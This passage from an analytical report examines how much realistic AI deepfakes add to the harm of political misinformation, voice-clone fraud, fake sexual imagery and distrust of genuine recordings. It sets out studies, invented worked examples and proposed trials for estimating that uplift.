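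AI's share has therefore probably risen since 2024, though how much is uncertain. The fall from seven to one in the US election to two to one in the Iran war overstates the change if wars attract more AI imagery than elections. They might, because few people have footage of a missile strike from the right angle, while politicians have given hours of interviews that someone can edit. A fairer comparison would count fakes from the November 2026 US midterm elections using the News Literacy Project's 2024 categories.

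### Common fakes and harmful fakes

A rare technique can still cause most of the harm. In a made-up example, people make 700 crude fakes and 100 AI fakes. Each crude fake reaches 2,000 people and misleads 10% of them, so the crude fakes mislead 140,000 people in total. Each AI fake reaches 20,000 people and misleads 12% of them, so the AI fakes mislead 240,000.

AI added fewer than 240,000 victims, because the people who made the fakes could have made crude ones instead. If the crude fakes had spread equally far, they would have misled 200,000 people, so the marginal uplift would be 40,000. If they had spread only half as far, they would have misled 100,000, and the uplift would be 140,000. An evaluator can't get either figure by counting fakes.

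Reports from the Dutch election of October 2025 fit the idea that a few AI fakes can attract a lot of attention. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) summarises research that found AI content was fairly rare, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content. The Observatory calls the AI content highly effective, but engagement doesn't show that anyone believed it. The figure also compares some successful deepfakes with ordinary posts, whereas measuring uplift would require comparing them with successful crude fakes.

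Even unconvincing fakes can spread widely. Full Fact found that many people shared AI images of supposedly captured US soldiers, although the images had visible watermarks. Some may not have looked closely, and others may not have cared whether the images were real.

The money creators earn from views may explain some of the volume of fakes. Copeland reports in the BBC article *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that online creators were profiting from what experts called an unprecedented wave of AI misinformation about the war. One fake video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames drew tens of millions of views. Creators who are paid for views have a reason to make spectacular videos whether or not the videos change anyone's beliefs.

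### Fakes that nobody records

What fact-checkers choose to check affects the ratio. They tend to examine posts that have already spread widely, that readers report, or that they have the tools to investigate. Sinha complained in 2024 that social media companies had put their money into debunking deepfakes, even though other kinds of misinformation were more common. This extra attention would make AI fakes seem more common than they are.

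Undetected fakes push the ratio the other way. Suppose a record contains 70 crude fakes and 10 AI fakes, and fact-checkers identified 80% of all crude fakes but only 40% of all AI fakes. The true numbers would be about 88 and 25, a ratio of 3.5 to one instead of seven to one. AI fakes would have been as common as crude ones only if fact-checkers were seven times as likely to identify a crude fake as an AI one. That seems unlikely for 2024, but the problem may be growing. During the Iran war, an expert told PolitiFact that fabrications were becoming harder to identify, even for experienced specialists.

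Databases of AI incidents have further gaps. The German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections and the WIRED project listed 78, but the Fund began collecting in September 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the small numbers could mean that there were few deepfakes or that the databases missed many.

The overlap between two databases can give a rough idea of how many cases both missed. Suppose the WIRED and German Marshall Fund databases used the same definition and covered the same period, and 52 cases appeared in both. WIRED would then have found 52 of the German Marshall Fund's 133 cases, or 39%. If it also found 39% of all cases, its 78 entries would imply a total of about 200. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

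The estimate would probably be too low, because famous fakes are likely to appear in both databases, which makes each seem more complete than it is. The method also can't account for fakes so convincing that nobody ever identifies them.

### Why creators leave AI use obvious

Kapoor and Narayanan think deceptive political deepfakes did little in 2024 because crude fakes were already cheap to make and demand for misinformation was limited. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) argue that many creators could make deceptive deepfakes but choose not to. They interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan they spoke to people who combat false information, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to political consultants, influencers and advertisers who produce content.

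The researchers classified AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile. Interviewees had expected mostly hidden, hostile fakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators put the prime minister's face on a dancing rapper and put opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene about failure. Some candidates authorised AI versions of themselves that spoke to voters in other languages.

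A US sample had a similar mix. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) examined 70 deepfakes about the 2024 presidential election and judged 78.3% unrealistic. Only 11.6%, or about eight, were both realistic and hostile. A count of all political deepfakes would therefore greatly overstate the number that could deceive people.

A picture can persuade people who know it is fake, which is one reason to make AI use obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, deliberately made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon. Shrivastav said that people who understand the message "do not care whether the image is real". If so, realism adds little when the aim is to make supporters admire a candidate. It could still matter when the aim is to make people believe a claim about a particular event, such as a withdrawal from an election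 or a freeze on savings.

Creators also feared the consequences of getting caught. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, stopped making AI videos for a time after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a scandal, and later added a visible watermark to the company's work. The owner of a successful Instagram page said that nobody in the industry would give more work to someone known for shady dealings.

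Indian fact-checkers saw fewer fakes made with the voice cloner ElevenLabs after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. A political campaign could surely have afforded that. Daepp and colleagues think the fee deterred people because paying tied their accounts to their real identities.

Fear of the law can't be the whole explanation, because politicians can sue over doctored interviews too, yet crude fakes were common in India. Perhaps someone who shares a mislabelled video can more easily call it an honest mistake, or perhaps the scandal made deepfakes seem especially disreputable. Taiwan has a law aimed specifically at deepfakes of candidates, but Daepp and colleagues did not interview creators there. The Indian creators who agreed to talk may also have been more law-abiding than those who did not, and they had reason to present themselves as law-abiding.

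The deterrents are much weaker for anonymous troll groups and people working from abroad. Daepp and colleagues suggest that these groups gain more from AI's efficiency than from its realism. One influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the wording of paid posts so that fact-checkers would not notice a coordinated campaign. Others used AI to work in languages they did not speak, or to turn text into video. These gains are production uplift, and many of them would not show up in counts of fake pictures and videos.

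Any forecast depends on why deceptive deepfakes are rare. Better tools should change little if the reason is that crude fakes work just as well. But if creators are holding back because they fear exposure, each deepfake might do considerable harm, and the number could rise quickly once people find a way to make them anonymously.

Researchers could test the second explanation when a country starts to enforce a new law against political deepfakes. They would count deepfakes and crude fakes before and after, and compare the changes with those in a similar country without such a law. A fall in deepfakes would suggest that fear of punishment deters creators. If crude fakes rose by the same amount, that would also suggest that creators had switched to making those instead.

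## Fraud, sexual imagery and general distrust

Measurements of how much realism adds to a political lie are a poor guide to how much it adds to a fraudulent phone call or a fake sexual image. Political experiments average small changes in belief over large audiences, but a fraudster needs only one person to act before checking. A sexual image can hurt the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. People can also start to doubt genuine recordings without ever seeing a deepfake. Evaluators therefore need a separate baseline and measurement for each of these harms.

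| Misuse | What realism does | Crude baseline | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Makes a caller seem to be someone the victim knows | An email, or a call in an ordinary voice | How many people pay or hand over information |
| Sexual imagery | Makes threats and rumours more believable, and may increase distress | Photo editing, a written rumour or nothing | Harm to each person depicted, and how many people are depicted |
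| General distrust | Gives people a reason to doubt genuine recordings | The doubt that crude edits and false reports already cause | Belief in genuine recordings, and support for people who falsely deny them |

### Recognising a cloned voice

In impersonation fraud, the central lie is about who is speaking. Once a victim accepts it, a request for money may seem reasonable.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the service used for the Biden robocall. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes for all the pairs of genuine recordings of one person, 83% of the pairs in which one clip was a clone, and only 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices.

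The clones did far better than real people with similar voices, and a similar voice may be the best that a caller who is not a skilled mimic can manage. But these listeners did not know that some voices were artificial. Another 300 people, who did know, correctly identified 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the genuine voices as real.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller gap. Listeners called clones human 58% of the time and genuine recordings 62% of the time in one experiment, and 70% and 72% in another. Generic AI voices, which don't imitate a specific person, passed as human only about 40% of the time. Each experiment had 50 listeners, who heard single sentences with breaths and background noise removed. A long conversation would give listeners more clues about whether a voice is real.

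All these listeners were strangers to the speakers, whereas a parent or colleague knows the voice.

In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones about as trustworthy as the recordings or less so, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy. But people who know a voice don't always detect a clone of it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which people who knew a university professor identified a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

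Familiarity could also help the fraudster. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a marketing professor who argues that a familiar voice lowers people's defences and recommends that families agree on a safe word. *VIPBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of how listeners judge cloned voices, may not settle whether familiarity has this effect, because its 100 speakers are all public figures.

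The baseline also depends on whether the person being imitated is a public figure or a private person. A political consultant could have hired an impersonator to play Joe Biden, but hardly anyone can imitate a particular stranger's daughter. Without a clone, a scammer has to use an ordinary voice and blame any difference on crying or a bad line. Cloning may therefore add more to family scams than it added to the robocall.

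People who recognise a voice do not necessarily do what the caller asks. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners could tell human speakers from AI voices reading the same scam scripts. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The study had just 22 participants and used generic voices, so it is weak evidence about clones. But the paper also cites research in which people went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion, so a call can evidently succeed without sounding perfect.

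In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024) measured compliance directly. Their automated caller persuaded many of 240 participants to disclose sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. To calculate uplift from that result, an evaluator would need to know how many participants a human caller would have persuaded. Even if a human caller would have persuaded just as many, automation could increase harm by allowing far more calls.

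### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. According to the police account in the South China Morning Post, the message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week.

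Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had been suspicious at first and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

This fraud is some of the best evidence that realism can matter. It began with a crude message that seems to have left the employee doubtful, and the employee sent the money after the call. A human impersonator on the phone might also have overcome those doubts, but it would have been very hard to stage a whole meeting of recognisable colleagues with actors.

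It is less clear how much of the deception happened live. Police said the fraudsters had created the fake participants from past video conferences, according to Construction Management, but that doesn't show whether the fakes could answer questions. If they could not, the fraud also depended on an employee willing to take instructions without asking questions.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* describes a scammer with a convincing voice who hung up after an executive asked a question the scammer couldn't answer. A rule that staff must call back on a known number would protect a company whether or not the caller's voice was cloned. Evaluators should therefore measure uplift both at companies that have such checks and at companies that don't.

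### What official losses count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table compares some of those losses with all reported losses from the same kinds of crime. Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.

| Crime | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | Share linked to AI |
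|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | $2.9 million | $122 million | 2.4% |

Victims also reported losing over $5 million to "distress" scams, which the FBI describes as using a cloned voice to imitate a loved one in trouble.

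These figures show that fraudsters can steal a great deal without any AI that victims notice, but the figures are a poor measure of what AI adds. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise AI was involved, and the most realistic fakes are the most likely to go unnoticed. But some victims of AI-assisted fraud would have paid an ordinary scammer too, so AI didn't add all of their losses.

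The AI category also combines losses from realistic fakes with losses from the volume of messages AI can produce. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-linked losses, and the FBI says these scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of different conversations and to make fake videos of celebrities and executives. Only the videos and voices count as realistic fakes here.

A few large cases can change the totals. One more loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled the AI-linked figure for business email compromise. The average loss in the AI-linked complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all business email compromise. AI may help fraudsters steal larger sums, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so discover the use of AI more often.

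Many victims never report a fraud. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes in 2025 cost over seven times the losses reported to the FBI. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure. If the federation simply scaled up the reported losses, its estimate accounts for victims who don't report the fraud, but not for those who don't realize AI was used.

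### A trial of compliance

A consented trial could show how much a cloned voice adds to a scam. Researchers would recruit pairs of friends who both agree that one of them may receive a simulated scam within three months. The other friend would separately agree to let researchers clone their voice, and would know when the clone will be deleted. Each participant would receive an account holding $50 of the study's money, with a code to keep private.

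Some weeks later, someone posing as the friend would ask for the code. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of these versions:

- a text message under the friend's name
- a call from a human impersonator
- a call in the friend's cloned voice
- a call in a cloned voice that the participant doesn't know

All the calls would use the same script and the same rules for answering questions. The clone of an unfamiliar voice would show whether any effect comes from recognising the friend rather than from AI voices in general. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) used a similar control when it tested how people judge a virtual character. Its participants heard the character speak in clones of a familiar and an unfamiliar voice, with the same words and appearance.

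The impersonator should prepare only as much as an ordinary scammer would, because a brilliant mimic would make the clone seem less useful than it is. The main outcome would be whether the participant gives away the code. Researchers would also record whether participants ask a test question or contact the friend another way. Participants who ignore the call would count as not complying, since a real scammer would get nothing from them either.

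Suppose 6% of people comply with the text, 10% with the ordinary impersonator and 18% with the clone. The clone would add 12 percentage points over the text but only eight over the impersonator. The trial would need about 290 people per group to detect that eight-point difference with 80% power, or about 3,800 per group if the clone raised compliance only from 10% to 12%.

Consent would make people more alert, so the compliance rates would probably be lower than in real life. The delay would reduce this effect, and Figueiredo and Carvalho's results suggest that some people comply despite a warning. The script should avoid kidnappings and other emergencies, and researchers should explain the deception as soon as the call ends. They could publish the compliance rates without explaining how to make a clone more convincing, much as *VIPBench* released its data without such guidance.

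### Sexual images that nobody has to believe

A fake sexual image can humiliate or frighten the person it depicts even when nobody believes it is real, for example if classmates pass it around as a joke. An "AI-generated" label may therefore do little to reduce the harm, much as labels failed to remove all the damage from political deepfakes. An experiment that measured only how many viewers believed the image would miss much of the harm.

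Kapoor and colleagues found that openly available AI models add considerable marginal risk when people use them to make sexual images of others. Their evidence mostly concerns ease of use. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, and one automated service had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. The newer models allowed people without expertise to target particular individuals, and developers could not enforce safeguards on models they had already released. These changes can add harm even if the images look no more realistic than before.

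Realism could still make the harm to each victim worse, probably most of all when the image is used as a threat. Someone who threatens to send an image to an employer has more power if the employer might believe it, and the victim may give in despite knowing that the image is false. Damage to a victim's reputation also depends on whether viewers believe the image or are at least unsure about it. The effect on distress is harder to predict because crude images can be degrading too, but a realistic one may add the fear that others will believe it.

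Ease of use affects how many people become perpetrators and victims. A political campaign that can't make a deepfake will probably find another way to attack its opponent, but a teenager who can't easily make a sexual image of a classmate may spread a rumour instead or do nothing. If many would do nothing, most of the harm from the easy tool is additional.

An invented example separates the effects of ease and realism. Suppose crude images depict ten students a year in a group of schools, and four of them suffer lasting harm. An easy tool then raises the number of students depicted to 50, and its more realistic images cause lasting harm to half of them, or 25 students. Ease alone would have raised the number harmed from four to 20, and realism alone would have raised it to five. The remaining four of the 21 additional cases come from the two changes occurring together.

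Actual figures on harm have to come from research with victims. Kapoor and colleagues cite work describing emotional and psychological tolls and extortion, and list these among the harms that existed before open models. That suggests serious harm does not depend on the latest improvements in realism, but it doesn't show how much harm those improvements add.

A survey could ask victims how real the image looked, who saw it, whether anyone used it to threaten them, and how it affected their health, work or schooling. Researchers could then compare people depicted in crude images with those depicted in realistic ones. They would have to account for how far each image spread and whether the victim knew the perpetrator, since either could matter more than realism. The survey should not require anyone to submit or view an image.

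Researchers can also study reputational damage without showing images. They could give employers a written description of a job applicant targeted by a sexual rumour, an obviously edited picture or a picture that looks genuine, and ask whether they would still interview the applicant. To study the effect of ease of use, they could count new victims before and after a widely used service closes. If equally realistic tools remained available to people with more skill, a fall in the number of new victims would mostly be due to the loss of an easy option.

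Financial losses are a particularly bad measure of the harm from fake sexual imagery. The FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints involving crimes against children in 2025, with total losses of $9,866. Some of these complaints may not have involved images, but the losses don't measure how serious the crimes were.

A law that banned only images a reasonable person would take for genuine would leave out crude images that also cause distress. Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, but support action against models tailored for this abuse and against distribution of the images. The non-profit Stop NCII already coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Removal can help whether an image is crude or realistic, though it can't reach every private or encrypted channel.

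### Doubt about genuine recordings

Realistic fakes may also do harm by making people unsure what to believe. In 2020, two communication researchers at Loughborough University published an experiment that tested this with 2,005 British adults. They used a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, appears to insult Donald Trump.

Participants saw a four-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that ended with it, or the full video, which reveals Peele and warns about deepfakes. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by the insulting name.

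| Version | Said yes | Said they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Four-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The deceptive clips misled no more people than the full video did, but they left more people uncertain. Uncertain participants also trusted news on social media less. The clips' resulting effect on trust was tiny, about 0.015 points on a four-point scale.

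That result is only weak evidence about realism. Every group saw a video, so the reveal may have reduced uncertainty that people already had, rather than uncertainty the clips created. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to feel uncertain, so the people who felt uncertain may have differed from the others in ways that affected their trust. Most importantly for uplift, nobody saw a crude version. A re-edited interview or a written quotation might have left just as many people unsure.

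Doubt can also benefit wrongdoers. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when the existence of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five studies of this effect, conducted between 2020 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults.

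Participants learned about real political scandals from a video or a text transcript. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misleading or a deepfake. Others read an apology, a simple denial or no response. In one study, 44% of people who had read about the scandal opposed the politician if he or she made no such claim, compared with 32% to 34% if he or she did. The claims worked even on supporters of the other party, but they mostly made no significant difference when people had seen the scandal on video.

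The text result shows that liars can benefit from doubt without realistic fakes, since nobody needs a deepfake to invent a written report, so that benefit belongs in the baseline. Realistic fakes add to the liar's dividend only if they make video easier to deny than it would be if only crude edits existed. The five studies suggest that by 2022 realistic fakes had added little or nothing in most cases.

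Video generators have improved greatly since then, so genuine video may no longer offer the same protection. Schiff and colleagues' latest study found some evidence that false claims of deepfakes might work better as awareness of deepfakes grew. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* often mistook genuine clips for AI, which is another reason to expect this, although they had been asked to look for fakes.

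In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged the same 40 recordings of human voices to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI, but only 62% of the time when the others were clones. Each condition had different listeners. The better fakes seem to have made people doubt genuine recordings, at least while they were trying to tell real voices from fake ones.

Some of this doubt is useful. It may lead an employee to ring head office before making a payment, or help the subject of a fake sexual image persuade others that it is false. Schiff and colleagues point out that if people find video very convincing, politicians will struggle to rebut deepfakes. But general suspicion has a serious drawback as a defence, because it also leads people to reject genuine recordings. If people see 99 genuine recordings for every fake and become ten percentage points more likely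 to reject any recording, they will reject 99 more genuine recordings for each additional fake they catch.

To test whether better fakes have increased the liar's dividend, researchers could repeat Schiff and colleagues' video experiment with the same scandals, but first randomly assign participants to see examples of current AI video, examples of crude edits, or something unrelated. If false denials worked better after the AI examples than after the crude ones, knowing about realistic fakes would give liars an extra advantage. If both kinds of examples helped liars equally, the advantage would come from knowing that people can fake video at all.

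## Combining the evidence into an estimate

An evaluator can combine experiments, case records and cost figures into one estimate by splitting harm into four quantities and multiplying them:

harm = fakes released × people reached per fake × effect per person × harm per unit of effect

The marginal uplift is this product calculated with realistic tools minus the same product calculated for the baseline. In the baseline, someone who would misleadingly edit an interview without realistic tools counts as releasing a crude fake, and someone who would give up counts as releasing nothing.

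For a political rumour, the effect per person is the chance that a viewer forms a false belief. Other misuses need different terms. A model of fraud would multiply the number of calls, the share that are answered, the share of answered calls that lead to a payment, and the average loss. For sexual imagery, the number of people depicted matters most. This kind of model is poorly suited to general distrust. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies similar terms but does not claim that its method works for diffuse harms that build up over time.

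### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Over a year, people release 100 crude fakes about a savings freeze, and each reaches 10,000 people. Belief in the rumour is 2 percentage points higher among viewers than in a control group that didn't see the fakes, so the fakes mislead 20,000 people. Realistic fakes with the same exposure would raise belief by 2.5 points and mislead 25,000 people, so realism adds 5,000.

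Suppose AI also makes fakes cheaper, so people release 150 of them. The fakes compete for attention, and the average reach falls to 8,000.

| Situation | Fakes | Reach of each | Share misled | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude fakes | 100 | 10,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Realistic fakes, same exposure | 100 | 10,000 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| Realistic fakes, greater volume | 150 | 8,000 | 2.5% | 30,000 |

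The further 5,000 comes from volume, not realism. Even if the 200,000 additional exposures had been to crude fakes, they would have misled 4,000 people.

The last term converts false beliefs into harm. If one in 50 misled savers withdraws money and loses $300 in interest and fees, the average harm is $6 per misled person, and the 5,000 extra people misled because the fake is realistic lose $30,000 in total. This assumes that they act on the rumour as often as the other people it misleads. People who needed a realistic video to be convinced may be less sure of the claim and so less likely to act.

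The model also counts exposures rather than people. A saver who sees three fakes counts three times, so the estimate is too high if many of the fakes reach the same audience.

### How wide the range is

The difference of 0.5 percentage points would come from an experiment, so it needs an interval. If the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 1.2 points and exposure is held at one million, the uplift from realism ranges from −2,000 to 12,000 people. The best estimate is still 5,000, but the data are also compatible with crude fakes working slightly better.

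The uplift could be negative if people use realistic fakes when crude ones would have misled more people. They may do this because they don't know which kind works better, or because they have other reasons to use AI. In a 2020 paper for CSET, Tim Hwang asked why a disinformation campaign would choose deepfakes over cruder fakes that are sometimes equally effective. An evaluator who cannot answer that question should keep the negative values in the range.

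With the greater volume included, the total uplift from AI ranges from 1,600 to 18,400 people. AI adds harm across that whole range, even if realism adds none.

Suppose exposure is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from half to twice the assumed million. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of −4,000 to 24,000, but both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each term from its range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. If the errors in the two terms are unrelated, the resulting 95% range is roughly −2,000 to 16,000.

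The evaluator can also vary one term at a time. The uplift ranges from 2,500 to 10,000 people when only exposure changes, and from −2,000 to 12,000 when only the effect changes. The effect produces the wider range, so more money should go into the experiment than into better view counts.

### Published estimates of this kind

The closest published estimates concern other kinds of content. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study by Jennifer Allen and two colleagues that multiplied persuasion by exposure. They tested how 130 headlines about Covid-19 vaccines affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. The experiments involved 18,725 people in total, according to Allen's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025). The researchers used the results to predict the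 effect of 13,206 links, then combined the predictions with Facebook's view counts.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged sceptical links, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points. One headline about a doctor who died after a vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links.

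Evaluators could use the same method for fakes. They would test crude and realistic versions of a sample of false claims, use the results to predict the difference for a larger collection of recorded fakes, and weight each prediction by views. The vaccine study could not measure the effect of realism because the headlines it compared made different claims.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots and campaign videos persuaded people about equally well in experiments with 10,417 people. Including the cost of reaching people, it estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with advertisements.

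That ranking depends on an assumption about how large an advertisement's effect is outside a survey, where nobody has to pay attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60% of the effect in the survey, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% for advertisements but did not reduce the effect of chatbots, which they acknowledge could overstate how well chatbots work. If they had used 14% for advertisements, the cost would have been about $7 per voter instead of $100. If they had also used 14% for chatbots, chatbots would have cost about $340 to $530 per voter.

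An estimate for fakes should therefore apply the same discount to crude and realistic versions unless there is evidence that they differ. Suppose the 2% and 2.5% in the worked example had come from a survey that made everyone watch. With the median discount, realism would add 700 people instead of 5,000. Across the full range of the experts' discounts, it would add between 50 and 3,000. But the experts were judging political persuasion by advertisements, and false beliefs about events may carry over from surveys better or worse.

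Cybersecurity researchers have gone further in estimating each term separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine models of cyberattacks, each with estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

### Evidence for each term

Counts of known fakes give a minimum for the number released, and production trials show how many more fakes a tool lets people make. A campaign that starts using AI partway through can provide evidence similar to a trial's. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian influence operation. DC Weekly mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite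 them. Its daily output then rose to 2.4 times the earlier level.

The researchers also tested 20 of the site's articles about Ukraine on 880 Americans. The older articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-assisted ones, but the difference was not significant. AI therefore seems to have increased the number of articles without noticeably changing their effect per reader. Other changes at the site may have contributed to the increase, and the study did not measure how many people read the additional articles.

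Cost models are less direct evidence of output. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated that language models could cut the cost of writing propaganda posts by up to 70%. If writing accounts for 20% of an operation's budget, a 70% saving on writing lowers the total cost of each post by 14%, so the same budget pays for about 16% more posts.

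Reach depends on who posts a fake and how platforms rank it. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts that X users flagged as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025. AI-generated posts received 40% more views on average than the other flagged posts. After the researchers adjusted for topic, media type, account size and other differences, the gap was 12%.

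If realistic fakes in the worked example reached 12% more people, they would mislead 28,000, and the uplift would rise from 5,000 to 8,000. But the 12% is a poor estimate of what realism adds to reach. An AI model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. The AI-generated posts were also about twice as likely to be entertainment, so some may have spread because they were amusing or strange. The study was observational, and the comparison posts included plain text and genuine footage as well as crude fakes.

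The effect per person should come from randomised experiments that compare the same claim in crude and realistic forms. The evaluator can adjust the results for differences between the participants and the real audience. For example, if realism mainly affects people with no firm view, and their share of the participants is twice their share of the real audience, the experiment will overstate the average effect on the real audience.

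The harm per unit of effect usually has the least evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and sexual imagery are well documented, but they found limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. The vaccine study shows one way to estimate this term. A fall of 2.28 percentage points in vaccination intentions across about 233 million Facebook users would be 5.3 million people, but Allen and colleagues estimated that at most about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. This implies that somewhat over half of the lost intentions would have led to a vaccination.

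### Using expert judgement

If there is no data for a term, an evaluator can ask experts for a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately before the evaluator combines them.

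The questions have to be narrow enough to answer. "How much harm do deepfakes add?" combines all four terms. It would be better to ask, "Of 100 people who would release a realistic video about frozen savings, how many would release a crude fake if they had no AI tool?" The evaluator should also tell the experts what to assume. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), participants estimated how likely an attacker with access to an AI model's capabilities was to succeed, but not how likely the attacker was to get that access. The evaluator would have to estimate the likelihood of access separately.

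An expert who expects realistic fakes to be convincing may also expect people to share them more. Combining one expert's answer about belief with another's about sharing would lose that connection. SaferAI's *Methodology* therefore takes all the answers for each simulation run from a single expert.

One detailed model may take experts up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI tried having a language model simulate experts, but the model's estimates closely tracked those of only one of two groups of human experts. AI answers may be useful for a first draft, but an evaluator should label them and not treat several answers from one model as independent opinions.

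### Rare and well-timed fakes

A single event can do more harm than all the ordinary fakes in a year. Suppose that, in a given year, a crude fake has a 0.8% chance of setting off a bank run that costs $500 million, and realistic fakes raise the chance to 1%. The expected uplift from this event is $1 million, more than 30 times the $30,000 from ordinary fakes in the worked example. Yet in 99 years out of 100 there would be no bank run, and anyone judging from the record would conclude that the fakes did little harm.

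Timing could matter more than realism in such a case. On the morning of 22 May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an apparent explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. According to CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, the US stock market dipped temporarily, but the incident ultimately did little harm. A written lie had a similar effect in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that there had been explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell briefly. These cases show that a fake can move markets without being a realistic video, but not whether the picture had more effect than text would have, because the written lie came from a trusted account.

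No practical experiment could measure the difference between a 0.8% and a 1% chance of a bank run. An evaluator can divide the bank run into steps and estimate the probability of each: the bank is already under pressure, a large account shares the fake before anyone denies it, enough customers try to withdraw money, and the bank cannot pay them. Realism may affect only the second and third steps, so the evaluator can ask bank supervisors and people who manage emergency communications about those.

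The expected figure of $1 million would be misleading on its own because it depends almost entirely on two small, uncertain probabilities. The report should give the ordinary and rare harms separately, with the probability and cost of the rare event. The SaferAI researchers also recommend modelling extreme events separately, because their own method probably underestimates total risk when a few events cause most of the damage.

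### How people adapt

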